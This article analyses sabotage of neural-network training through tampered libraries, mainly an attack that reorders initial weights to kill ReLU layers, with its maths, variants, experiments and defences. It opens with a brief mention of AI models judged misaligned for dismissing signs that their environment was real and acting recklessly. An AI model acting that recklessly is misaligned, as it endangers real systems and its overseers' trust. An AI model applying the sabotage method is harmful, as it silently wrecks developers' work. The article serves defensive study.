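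Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The upload was part of an assigned cybersecurity exercise, so it is weak evidence of what criminals want from a compromised package.

### What the attackers wanted

The attacks on PyPI packages had rather similar aims:

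| Package | Time available | What the attackers sought |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to 5 days | SSH keys, environment variables and files from the home folder |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, December 2024 | 12 h 24 min and 1 h | Processor time for mining cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords |
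| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | 1 h 43 min | SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords, keys for AI services and continuing remote access |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November 2026 | About 45 min | Credentials for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions |

(Kubernetes is a system for managing programs across many computers.)

Only torchtriton and Ultralytics were closely related to training neural networks. Developers mainly use LiteLLM and Agent Framework to build programs around existing models. None of the incident reports describes an attacker altering a model, its training data or its initial weights.

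This supports the objection that someone who controls a library has more to gain from other attacks than from sabotaging a neural network. A stolen cloud login is useful whoever it belongs to, and the October attacker was testing such logins the same day. A saboteur may wait months for any benefit.

A public registry is also a poor place to attack one company. The saboteur would have to publish a malicious version, hope that the right developer installed it within an hour or two, and accept that thousands of strangers would receive it too. One of them might compare its results with an earlier run and become suspicious. The saboteur could reduce this risk by making the code act only on the target's machines, but would still have to get it past the people who examine new releases.

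The objection seems right for financially motivated criminals. It is a weaker argument that sabotage does not happen, because theft and mining are easier to notice. Ultralytics users saw their processors working too hard, and the March version of LiteLLM crashed a machine. Stealing data also creates network traffic that can be detected. Code that reorders initial weights needs no network connection and very little processor time, and its only visible effect is a neural network that learns badly.

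A list of discovered incidents therefore probably contains too few cases of sabotage, though it does not show how many are missing. This bias does not affect every method of detection. Singh found the October files by comparing the package with its public source, which would reveal an added file whatever its purpose, but not a change made only on the victim's machine.

Theft also does not rule out later sabotage. The October version let its operator run new code on infected machines every hour. The operator could have sold that access to someone with a grudge against a particular victim. There is no sign that this happened, but the access was more than enough for the attack that Grosse and colleagues describe.

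### Malware that altered calculations

At least one group wrote malware to make calculations come out wrong. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a set of Windows programs with core components from 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage malware. The part that altered calculations was a driver, a program that runs with the operating system's privileges. As Windows read files from the disk, the driver changed the code of selected programs in memory.

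The driver looked for programs built with Intel's compiler and used 101 rules to recognise and replace pieces of their code. Most dealt with ordinary instructions for controlling a program, but one inserted code that rescaled the values in three of the program's internal arrays. SentinelLABS concludes that the purpose was to tamper with numerical results, because this code had nothing to do with gaining access or spreading.

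To find the intended targets, the researchers ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of the patterns. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA 970, PKPM and MOHID, which engineers and scientists used for work such as crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water. LS-DYNA also appears in public reporting on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research. SentinelLABS has not identified all the targeted programs and cannot say exactly what the three arrays represent.

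A user could expose the sabotage by repeating a calculation on another computer. The malware reduced that risk by using weak or default administrator passwords to copy itself to other machines on the same network, so that a second computer would give the same wrong answer. It also did not install itself if it found certain security products. Nearly a decade before the report, someone uploaded its main component to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and almost none of those programs detect it even now.

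This attack is fairly similar to that of Grosse and colleagues. In both, the victim's program still runs and produces plausible numbers, and the attacker gains only if the victim trusts them. Rerunning the program on a second machine would not help the victim of a tampered library either, if both machines had installed the same copy. A small loss of accuracy is even easier to overlook in a neural network, because training is partly random and two untampered runs can differ slightly, whereas two runs of an engineering calculation should normally agree.

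However, fast16 is weak evidence about ordinary machine-learning developers. SentinelLABS attributes it to a well-resourced, long-running programme and believes its targets were of national importance. Few companies training an image classifier face an attacker with comparable resources. The report shows that someone built a tool for corrupting calculations, but it names no victim and documents no damage, so it does not establish how well the tool worked.

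### An accusation of sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The former intern has denied responsibility.

Reports circulating at the time put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said the incident had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the company was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

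ByteDance is a party to the dispute, so its account does not settle who did what. But the company says that interference with its training happened and cost it money, and it alleges sabotage rather than theft. If its account is correct, the person responsible was an insider. An insider already has access to the training code and the machines it runs on, and so does not need a drive-by download or a malicious package on PyPI.

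## How reordering the initial weights disables a network

The attack by Grosse and colleagues needs two neighbouring layers of ReLU neurons. Together the layers compute

y = ReLU(B · ReLU(A · x + a) + b)

where x is a list of n inputs, A and B are the weight matrices of the first and second layer, and a and b are their biases. Each row of A contains the incoming weights of one first-layer neuron. Each column of B contains the weights that the second layer applies to one first-layer neuron's output. The library draws all the weights at random as usual, and the attacker's code then moves them to different places within the same matrix.

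The attack also needs non-negative inputs. Pixels meet this condition if the developer scales them to between 0 and 1, which Grosse and colleagues call the standard normalization. Deeper in the network, a layer's inputs usually come from an earlier ReLU, which never outputs a negative number.

### Grouping and crossing the weights

The attacker's code first splits the weights of A by signed value into a small half and a large half, so −1.2 counts as smaller than −0.1. Because the library draws weights symmetrically around zero, almost all the weights in the small half are negative and almost all those in the large half are positive. The code then puts the small half in the upper rows and the large half in the lower rows, in random order within each block.

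A neuron in the upper rows now multiplies inputs that are never negative by weights that are nearly all negative. Its sum is below zero, so it outputs zero for every image. A neuron in the lower rows has a positive sum for every image.

Next the code rearranges B by columns. The large weights go into the left-hand columns, which multiply the upper neurons' outputs, all of which are zero. The negative weights go into the right-hand columns, which multiply the lower neurons' positive outputs. Every sum in the second layer is therefore negative, and ReLU turns them all into zero. Grosse and colleagues describe this as "crossing" the two matrices.

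The operation separates the weights in one pass, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network.

### A four-by-four example

Suppose both layers have four neurons, there are four inputs, and the biases are zero. The library draws these sixteen weights for A, shown on the left, and the attacker's code reorders them as shown on the right:

```
        A as drawn                    A reordered
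  0.5  −0.2   1.0  −0.6        −0.2  −0.6  −1.2  −0.5
 −1.2   0.4   0.1   0.8        −0.1  −0.8  −1.0  −0.4
  0.2  −0.5  −0.1   1.2         0.5   1.0   0.4   0.1
 −0.8   0.6  −1.0  −0.4         0.8   0.2   1.2   0.6
```

For the input x = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1), the original matrix gives the sums 0.3, −0.15, 1.1 and −1.4. After ReLU, the outputs are (0.3, 0, 1.1, 0). The reordered matrix gives −1.6, −1.4, 1.3 and 2.1, so the outputs are (0, 0, 1.3, 2.1).

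Let B contain the same sixteen numbers, with the positive ones moved to the left:

```
        B reordered
  0.4   0.8  −0.5  −0.1
  1.2   0.1  −0.2  −1.0
  0.5   0.6  −0.8  −0.4
  0.2   1.0  −1.2  −0.6
```

The first sum in the second layer is 0.4 · 0 + 0.8 · 0 − 0.5 · 1.3 − 0.1 · 2.1 = −0.86. The other three are −2.36, −1.88 and −2.82. The network outputs four zeros, as it would for any other input without negative numbers.

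Reordering the weights in A leaves their mean at 0 and their variance at 0.4875, because neither depends on where a number is in the matrix. The variance is close to the He initialization target of 2/4 = 0.5, so a developer who checked these statistics would find nothing unusual. A histogram of the weights would not change either.

In principle, a random draw could produce the same arrangement. If the small block takes up a share r of an m-by-n matrix, the chance is

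(r·m·n)! · ((1 − r)·m·n)! / (m·n)!

which is the number of ways to order the weights within the two blocks, divided by the number of ways to order all of them. For the four-by-four matrix A, this is 8! · 8! / 16!, or 1 in 12,870. Any two of the four rows could be the negative ones and do the same damage if B matched them, which raises the chance to 1 in 2,145 for A, but B would have to come out crossed as well. The first layer of the clothing classifier has 307,328 weights, and there the formula gives about 1 in 10^92,512.

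### Why training does not repair the damage

Training would normally correct a bad start, but here it has no signal to work with. Write u for the sums in the first layer, h for their values after ReLU and z for the sums in the second layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight that connects first-layer neuron j to second-layer neuron i is

∂L/∂B[i,j] = ∂L/∂y[i] · ReLU′(z[i]) · h[j]

where L is the loss and ReLU′ is the slope of ReLU, which is 0 for a negative sum. Every z[i] is negative, so every gradient in B is zero. The gradient for a first-layer weight contains the same slopes:

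∂L/∂A[j,k] = ReLU′(u[j]) · x[k] · Σᵢ B[i,j] · ReLU′(z[i]) · ∂L/∂y[i]

The weight gradient is also zero, even for the lower neurons in the first layer, which are active. The biases don't change either, since their gradients have the same factors. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam both leave weights with zero gradients unchanged.

An untampered network also has many neurons that output zero for any given image. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced He initialization, assumes that the slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (Singh and Sreejith, 2021) likewise gives a probability of one half that a neuron starts out dead. But the attack makes the same neurons output zero for every image, whereas in an ordinary network a neuron that outputs zero for a shoe may well respond to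 a shirt and learn from it.

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines this condition precisely. A neuron's dead set is the set of inputs for which it outputs zero, and the neuron is dead if this set includes every possible input. A layer is dead if all its neurons are dead, and one dead layer makes the whole network dead. The attack therefore works on any pair of neighbouring layers that all the data must pass through.

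Whole layers can also die by chance. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) mentions that ordinary random weights sometimes make every neuron in a layer negative, which blocks all updates, and that this is more likely in deeper networks.

### What the standard recipe takes for granted

Kaiming He and colleagues derived their variance of 2/n by assuming that the weights are independent and have mean zero and a symmetric distribution. Reordering doesn't change the overall mean or variance, but it breaks the independence. If one weight in an upper row is negative, the rest of the row almost certainly is too.

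In the first layer of the clothing classifier, with independent weights and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a neuron's sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.8. After the reordering, an upper neuron's sum has a mean of about −15.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6.

Researchers have also used the arrangement of weights to improve training. Singh and Sreejith made the incoming weights of each neuron negatively correlated, so that high and low weights tended to balance out, and found that such networks could train faster. The attack does the opposite by giving a neuron weights of the same sign. Cai, Chen and Qiao (2024), in *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, trained ReLU networks only by reordering their initial weights. They proved that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function of one variable this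 way. Their result makes it less surprising that a bad order can prevent a network from training.

### The probability that a neuron is inactive

Grosse and colleagues estimate how likely an upper neuron is to be inactive. They assume that the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the small block takes half of them, it contains the lower half of the bell curve. The mean and variance of a weight in that block are

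μ_S = −σ · √(2/π) ≈ −0.80σ

σ_S² = σ² · (1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.36σ²

The neuron adds up n products of a weight and an input. If the inputs have mean μ_x and variance σ_x², and the bias is zero, the sum has

mean = n · μ_x · μ_S

variance = n · (μ_S² · σ_x² + σ_S² · σ_x² + σ_S² · μ_x²)

The mean grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, grows only with √n. With more inputs, the mean therefore lies more standard deviations below zero.

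Inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. Substituting these gives a mean of about −0.40 · n · σ and a standard deviation of about 0.42 · √n · σ. Dividing one by the other gives −0.96 · √n. The sum of many similar random terms is roughly normal, so the probability that the neuron is inactive is Φ(0.96 · √n), where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations:

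| Inputs to the neuron (n) | Mean divided by standard deviation | Estimated probability of being inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.9 | 97% |
| 16 | −3.8 | over 99.99% |
| 784 | −26.8 | practically 100% |

σ cancels out in the division, so at zero bias it makes no difference whether the library uses the variance from He or from Glorot initialization.

The estimate for n = 4 is too low. If all four weights are negative and none of the inputs are, the sum cannot be positive, as in the example above. The estimate misses 3% because it uses a bell curve, which always has a tail on the other side of zero. In a real matrix, slightly fewer than half of the weights may be negative. A few positive weights then end up in the small block, but they are the ones closest to zero.

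A positive bias works against the attack. The 2019 manuscript used a bias of 0.1 in its fully connected networks, which lowers the estimate for n = 4 to about 96% with He initialization and has practically no effect at n = 784. (Both versions of the paper have a general formula in which the bias counts twice as much as it should according to the equations leading up to it. At zero bias the mistake has no effect.)

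The inputs affect the result only through the ratio σ_x²/μ_x², which is 1/3 for evenly spread values and higher for images that are mostly black with a few bright areas. At a ratio of 2, the sum for n = 784 is still about 14.5 standard deviations below zero. Grosse and colleagues mean this when they write that the attack does not depend on the data. An attacker who has never seen the victim's images can still expect it to work if no pixel values are negative.

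### The soft knockout attack

Crossing two matrices completely stops all learning, and the victim would notice that. Grosse and colleagues therefore weaken the attack in two ways. The soft knockout attack changes the share r of weights that go into the small block:

1. Take the weight matrices in the order in which the library initializes them.
2. In each matrix, separate the smallest share r of the weights from the rest.
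3. In the first, third and every other odd-numbered matrix, fill the upper rows with the small weights and the lower rows with the large ones.
4. In the even-numbered matrices, fill the left-hand columns with the large weights and the right-hand columns with the small ones.

With r = 1/2, this is the complete version. With r = 0.2, only a fifth of the first-layer neurons are inactive, while four fifths of the columns in B contain large weights. Most of these columns therefore multiply positive outputs instead of zeros.

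This also disrupts the second layer. The weights in a row of B add up to roughly zero, and the columns that multiply zeros contain large weights, so the weights in the remaining columns add up to a negative number on average. Grosse and colleagues omit the calculation for the second layer, saying that it is longer but similar. A rough version for the clothing classifier treats the outputs of all active first-layer neurons as equal. On average, the sum for a second-layer neuron is about 3.7 standard deviations below zero for r = 0.25 and about 2.2 for r = 0.2.

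Lowering r from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the probability that a second-layer neuron starts out active from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 74. The layer has 49 neurons, so the chance that at least one of them is active rises from less than 1% to nearly 50%. One active neuron lets some gradient through, and the resulting updates can reactivate others. This probably explains why Grosse and colleagues found soft knockout hard to control, with networks either failing completely or recovering.

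### The shift attack

The shift attack is meant to give finer control. It keeps the two blocks at about half each and moves one matrix slightly out of line with the other:

1. In each matrix, separate the negative weights from the rest.
2. Fill the rows of A and the columns of B as in the complete attack.
3. Move every column of B to the right by s positions, and put the columns that fall off the right-hand edge back on the left.

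Now s columns of positive weights multiply positive outputs, so part of the signal can get through. The pseudocode in the later version of the paper shifts the rows of A instead. For two layers this has the same effect, because s active neurons also connect to the next layer through positive weights.

In the four-by-four example, a shift of s = 1 turns B into this:

```
        B shifted by one
 −0.1   0.4   0.8  −0.5
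 −1.0   1.2   0.1  −0.2
 −0.4   0.5   0.6  −0.8
 −0.6   0.2   1.0  −1.2
```

The earlier input still produces four zeros, although the first sum is now only −0.01. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first layer outputs (0, 0, 1.0, 0.2) and the second layer outputs 0.7, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.76. The network can learn from this input but not from the earlier one. A shift of s = 2 would line up all the positive weights with the positive outputs and undo the crossing.

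Grosse and colleagues equate s with the number of neurons that remain active in a fully connected network, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. The first layer of the clothing classifier has 392 neurons, of which about 196 are active after the reordering. With s = 8, each second-layer neuron receives 8 of their outputs through positive weights and 188 through negative ones. Its sum is about 17 standard deviations below zero, so the whole layer should be inactive and the network should learn nothing. Yet Grosse and colleagues report networks that learned with this setting, though badly. They say that they leave the exact reshaping of the matrices out of the paper, and the code behind the experiments may well do something different there. The reported results would make more sense if s of the 49 neurons in the second layer stayed active.

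### Convolutional layers

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image. A filter is a small grid of weights, for example 3 × 3, that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The results form a new image, called a channel. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer has a separate grid of weights for each of these channels.

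The attack treats filters like rows and channels like columns. In the first of two convolutional layers, the attacker's code spreads the small weights over half of the filters. Each of these filters then produces a negative sum at every position in the image, so ReLU sets its entire channel to zero. In the second layer, the code rearranges the weights within every filter, putting the negative weights in the grids for the channels that are still active and the positive weights in the grids for the empty channels. All the output channels are then likely to be zero.

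The attacker can shift the channels within a filter to let some signal through. A fully connected layer has only one shift, but in a convolutional layer the attacker can choose a different shift for each filter and how many filters to shift. The soft knockout version has a similar second setting, the number of filters to soften. Grosse and colleagues tried both attacks with either one or sixteen filters.

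The estimate for fully connected layers also applies to convolutional layers if n is the number of weights in a filter. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so the sum is about five standard deviations below zero.

### When the attack would not work

The most fragile assumption is that the inputs are not negative. Many training scripts subtract the average brightness from the pixels, which makes about half of the values negative. The mean of the inputs and the mean of an upper neuron's sum are then both close to zero. In the clothing classifier, the attack would still silence the second layer for images brighter than average. For darker images, the negative weights in the upper rows would produce positive sums, which the positive columns of B would pass on. The network would therefore receive a training signal from roughly half of the images.

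Centring the inputs does less for deeper layers, because ReLU makes its outputs non-negative again. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) illustrates the difference, without an attacker, in ReLU networks that learned 50 tasks one after another. After the first task, 98.5% of first-layer neurons were dead with uncentred inputs, and none were with centred inputs. But centring only the inputs left the whole second layer dead by the last task. Also centring the values between the layers left no second-layer neurons dead at that point.

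Batch normalization does something similar in many networks, adjusting each neuron's sums across a batch of images so that their mean is zero. The attack works by pushing those sums far below zero, so a normalization step before ReLU would largely cancel it. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) found up to 75% dead neurons in a fully connected layer of an untampered ReLU network without batch normalization, and substantially fewer with it. The formula Grosse and colleagues start from has no normalization step.

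Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, would also weaken the attack because they let data bypass the two silent layers. Many large networks have both residual connections and some form of normalization, so the attack as published mainly threatens simpler designs like the clothing classifier and LeNet, the small convolutional network from the experiments.

The effect also depends on the activation function. He and colleagues describe leaky ReLU, which is meant to avoid zero gradients by multiplying negative sums by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. With leaky ReLU, the reordered network would start with very weak gradients, but all its weights could still change.

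The older sigmoid function never outputs exactly zero, so Grosse and colleagues designed a separate attack for it that replaces the weights instead of reordering them. Nearly all the new weights are very small, and a single line of large ones preserves the matrix's original mean and variance. The small weights make the gradients vanish as they pass back through the network.

### Small networks

Small networks resist the reordering attacks. Grosse and colleagues tried the attacks on a credit-decision network with 14 inputs and a spam-detection network with 56. They explain that the matrices are too small for the statistics to be reliable. The formulas above for the first and second layers rely on adding up many terms so that chance variations even out.

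The blocks also don't line up with whole rows in the credit network. Its first hidden layer has seven neurons, so A has 98 weights, and half of them fill three and a half rows. One neuron therefore has both negative and positive weights, and it may respond to some inputs and not to others. That neuron is a seventh of the layer, whereas one mixed neuron in the clothing classifier would be one of 392.

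For these networks, the researchers used an optimizer to search for harmful weights:

minimize Σ_c Σ_j F_c(X_j), while keeping ‖W_i‖ constant for every layer

Here F_c(X_j) is the network's output for class c on example j, and ‖W_i‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i. The search makes the outputs as small as possible without changing the overall size of the weights. As written, it requires the victim's data and the complete network, which the attacker does not have. Grosse and colleagues got reasonable results by using random inputs in place of the data and fresh random matrices in place of the later layers. The search took less than a second. It is less stealthy than reordering because it changes the individual weights and preserves only their overall size.

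Grosse (2020) explains in the doctoral thesis *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?* that this method came first. Thomas Trost then developed it into the soft knockout attack, and Marius Mosbach suggested the shift.

### Cruder ways to sabotage training

An attacker who controls the library has simpler options than reordering the weights, such as shrinking them with one multiplication. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that, in a model with ten convolutional layers, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of the recommended 0.02 to 0.06 would make the gradient that reaches the second layer about 17,000 times too small.

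Grosse and colleagues tested three of these simpler attacks:

- They set the variance of the weights to 2/fan-out, where He initialization uses 2/fan-in. Training took longer on the credit and spam data, and more of the credit networks failed to converge, but accuracy on spam did not change.
- They lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001. On the credit data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training took longer and accuracy fell.
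- They used extreme dropout on the spam data and MNIST, again with slower training and lower accuracy. The paper calls the dropout probability "very large" but gives rates of 0.005 and 0.01, which are probably the shares of connections that the network kept.

The 2019 manuscript rejects these methods because a victim could notice or avoid them, not because they were harmless. For instance, a script that adjusts the learning rate during training may cancel out the attacker's change. The manuscript also considers physical sabotage, such as destroying equipment or slowing down processors, but this is easy to detect and requires more access than placing a malicious library.

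The case against dropout as a means of attack looks weaker now. Grosse and colleagues considered only an attacker who raises the dropout rate. *Dropout Attacks* (2023) instead has the attacker manipulate which neurons the network drops, so that the operation still appears to work as specified. In one experiment on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the attack cut the precision for one chosen class from 81.7% to 47.1% without lowering the model's overall accuracy. A corrupted dropout function in a library would be enough to carry out the attack against victims who use dropout.

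## What the attack did in experiments and whether a developer would notice

Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks for each setting of the attack, each from a different random seed, and another 50 from the same seeds without tampering. They used the clothing classifier for both Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, training it for 300 epochs. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes, they trained LeNet for 200 epochs. The main experiments all used He initialization and the Adam optimizer with its default learning rate of 0.001.

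For each network, they recorded the best test accuracy and the epoch in which it occurred. Using the best epoch slightly overstates the accuracy of every network, whether or not it was tampered with. The epoch number can also mislead. A network that never learns stays at about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, and its best epoch is usually the first, so a complete failure can look like very fast training.

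### Results of the two attacks

| Data and network | Attack | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Soft knockout, r above 0.3 | Over 90% | Guessing |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Soft knockout, r = 0.25 | Over 90% | Mostly guessing |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Soft knockout, r = 0.2 | Over 90% | Mostly normal, but later |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Shift of 4 or 8 | Over 90% | Around 50% |
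| MNIST, fully connected | Shift of 4 or 8 | Over 98% | At most about 50%, with several networks guessing |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Soft knockout | 65% | Below 50% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Shift of 4 | 65% | Mostly guessing |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Shift of 8, one filter | 65% | About 43% on average |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Shift of 8, sixteen filters | 65% | About 50% on average |

Soft knockout is a poor way to sabotage fully connected networks unnoticed. At r = 0.25, the network learns nothing, so the victim starts looking for a fault. At r = 0.2, most networks recover and the victim loses only some training time. This is more recoveries than the rough estimate in the previous section suggests, perhaps because real images differ much more in brightness than the estimate assumes.

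The attack worked better on LeNet, where the researchers used r = 0.2 in every second layer and r = 0.5 in the others. But these networks typically reached their best accuracy near the start of training and then got worse, which a developer who watched the accuracy from epoch to epoch would find odd.

In the 2019 manuscript, Grosse and colleagues tried soft knockout with r = 0.45 on the small credit and spam networks, and accuracy mostly stayed the same. On the spam data it sometimes improved, though training took longer on average. The optimizer-based attack for small networks either stopped the networks' learning completely or delayed it. According to the manuscript, training time on the small datasets increased two to ten times.

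The shift attack came closest to what the attacker wants. The Fashion-MNIST networks still learned, but they took around 50 epochs longer to reach their best result and ended at an accuracy that a developer might blame on a hard task. However, the attacker must choose the shift s without knowing the task. Ten active neurons were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST, and twelve on Fashion-MNIST, so a slightly larger shift would have left accuracy normal. A shift of 4 suited Fashion-MNIST but made most of the CIFAR-10 networks fail. The manuscript suggests, but does not test, choosing the share of active connections according to the size of the victim's network, since people build larger networks for harder tasks.

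Grosse and colleagues say the network loses accuracy because too few working neurons are left. That is probably only part of the explanation. In principle, even two active neurons can separate ten classes if the earlier layers place the classes along an arc, because the last layer can then pick out each one. They do not report results for an untampered network with only eight neurons in its second layer, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of having few neurons from the effect of initializing them badly.

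### Other optimizers, initializers and learning rates

The later version of the paper says that changing the initializer, optimizer, learning rate or activation function does not prevent the attack. The evidence differs a lot between the four.

In the most direct test, Grosse and colleagues repeated the shift attack with s = 8 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST using Glorot initialization. Networks with He initialization did better both with and without the attack, but neither method protected networks from it.

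The experiments on MNIST used a shift of 4 and learning rates of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0005. Higher rates improved accuracy somewhat but made more networks fail completely. Networks reached their best result sooner at the lower rate, but that result was no better. Across the rates, the best accuracy rose from 40% to 55%, compared with 99% for an untampered network. A developer who tuned the learning rate would therefore see some improvement and might keep tuning.

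The researchers compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent only on the small credit and spam networks, using the optimizer-based attack. Adam reached higher accuracy, and did so sooner, with and without tampering. The claim that the shift attack also works with stochastic gradient descent rests on the mathematical argument that no optimizer can use a gradient of zero. This argument is sound for completely inactive neurons, but it does not predict how well each optimizer would train the remaining neurons.

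The sigmoid results come from the separate attack that replaces the weights. On MNIST, it kept accuracy slightly below 70%. On the credit data, accuracy fell only slightly, to about 90%, but training took as many as 2,000 epochs instead of roughly 1,200. These results show that another activation function has its own weakness, but not whether reordering would harm a sigmoid network.

### What the developer sees during training

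A developer who trains the clothing classifier with a tampered library sees the loss fall and then level off. Grosse and colleagues plotted the loss with and without the attack and found that the two curves clearly differ, but that either could come from ordinary training. A victim has only one curve and so cannot compare them. The training and test results also stay close together, because the damaged network cannot memorise its training images. This rules out overfitting, which developers probably check for first, and suggests that the network is too small or the task too hard.

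The developer can compare the loss with one fixed baseline, the loss from assigning equal probability to all ten classes, which is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the loss settles at 1.2, for example, the network has learned something, but the developer cannot tell from that figure how much more it could have learned.

Repeating the run with new seeds might help a developer notice the attack. Some of the untampered networks also did badly, reaching only 60% or 80% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so one poor result is no reason for suspicion. A tampered library would make nearly every seed do badly. But a developer who has never seen a good run on the task would most likely conclude from this that the task is hard.

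Enlarging the network would be more informative. If the attacker has fixed s at 8, a layer of 500 neurons has no more active neurons than a layer of 49, and accuracy should barely change. An attacker who scales s with the layer avoids this symptom, and the victim may then get a good result from a network that is larger and slower than necessary. The manuscript counts that as a success for the attacker too.

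The easiest way to detect the attack is to test the library on a task where developers know roughly what accuracy to expect. On MNIST, for example, an accuracy of 50% would expose the library at once. The manuscript warns of an arms race in which the attacker leaves networks alone if their shape matches a well-known benchmark.

Accuracy may also be too narrow a measure. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, compared ordinary methods of drawing initial weights, mainly for networks that process graphs such as links between web pages. The method affected how well the trained models withstood inputs altered to fool them, with gaps of up to 50%, and some of the more robust methods did not reduce accuracy on normal data. They did not study tampering, but a developer who checked only accuracy would miss such a difference.

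### Plotting the weights and shuffling them

The reordering is obvious if a developer plots the weight matrix as a grid of coloured squares. Untampered initial weights look like noise, while reordered ones form blocks of light and dark. For a convolutional network, the developer can plot each filter's output for one image, and the silenced filters come out blank. The manuscript shows both kinds of plot from real experiments.

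Few people make such plots, because they assume the initial weights are random and because storing all the weights of a large network takes a lot of space. Space is a weak reason here, because the attack happens before training and one picture of each matrix is enough.

Grosse and colleagues state that shuffling the weights undoes the attack, but they do not show an experiment. For the reordering attacks, the claim follows because the library draws the numbers in a matrix independently from one distribution, which makes every order equally likely. Shuffling therefore restores the kind of matrix the library should have supplied, as long as the shuffle does not itself rely on tampered code. In a convolutional layer, the shuffle has to mix weights between filters because the attack fills whole filters with small values.

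The shuffle has to come before training, because shuffling the weights later can destroy what the network has learned. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) reports experiments in which researchers shuffled the weights within each layer after 500 or 2,000 training steps, and performance fell to no better than that of the original initial weights. In the extreme case, a network is trained only by reordering its weights, as in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, so everything it learns is stored in their order.

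Shuffling also does not fix the sigmoid attack, which replaces the weights instead of moving them. The developer would have to draw new weights with code from another source.

In the doctoral thesis, Grosse says that the attack is straightforward to defeat once a user knows about it, so whether it is dangerous depends on how many users would think of it.

### The forum study

To find out, Grosse searched the popular question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange in November 2019 and January 2020. Searches for phrases such as "neural networks low accuracy" found 332 posts, which Grosse read by hand. Grosse set aside duplicates, unrelated questions and posts with no replies, then sorted the rest by symptom, apparently without a second reader to check the classification. There were 21 questions about overfitting, 115 about networks that did badly on both training and test data,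 and 23 that were unclear.

(The published counts do not add up. The exclusions come to 210 posts, which would leave 122, but the three groups contain 159.)

The 115 questions describe roughly what a victim would experience. For 32.2% of them, somebody suggested a bug, and for 31.3% a problem with the data. For 30.4%, somebody advised changing the model, and for 27.8% changing the optimizer, the loss function or similar settings. Many questions received several kinds of advice.

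Only four of the 115, or 3.5%, drew a reply that might have exposed the attack. Three of those replies went to people whose networks were not learning at all or whose loss was growing out of control, and the attacker tries to avoid both. The fourth went to someone whose symptoms matched those of the attack, and advised them to "gradient check your implementation with a small batch of data". A gradient check compares the gradients from the code with estimates made by changing each weight slightly. The library would pass this check because its gradients are mathematically correct, but someone looking at the numbers might wonder why so many are zero.

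Grosse and colleagues conclude from this that people are not aware of how much the initial weights matter. The study supports the narrower claim that, around the start of 2020, someone who described these symptoms on a public forum was unlikely to get advice that pointed to the initial weights. It cannot show what victims would do, because nobody in the study had a tampered library. The posts also probably over-represent beginners and stubborn problems, because people who find a fault by themselves or ask a colleague do not post on a forum.

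Counting questions also ignores how many people read each answer. One of the four revealing replies advised looking for layers with "suspiciously skewed activations (either all 0, or all nonzero)", which is almost exactly what the complete attack produces. That reply had a rating of 167, while the other three had 0 or 1. Thousands of developers may have read it, including some whose networks were merely mediocre.

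Developers could also repair the damage without discovering the attack. Of the 115 questions, 14.8% received advice from a category that includes adding batch normalization, which would probably cancel most of the attack. The advice about models included "change the initializer", which would work if the developer wrote the new initializer by hand but not if it came from the tampered library. The study is about whether a reply would expose the attacker, but a developer mostly wants a working network.

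Its age also matters, because developers can now ask an AI assistant that can read the script, run it and plot every layer, which a stranger on a forum could not do. It is unclear whether an assistant would suspect the initialization. Researchers do not seem to consider the subject settled, since *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) still describes tampering with the randomness in machine learning, including weight initialization, as an often overlooked form of attack.

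### A later experiment with reordered weights

All of these results come from simple networks that were already old-fashioned in 2019. No one seems to have published a test of the reordering attack on networks with normalization layers or residual connections, or on transformers, the design behind current language models.

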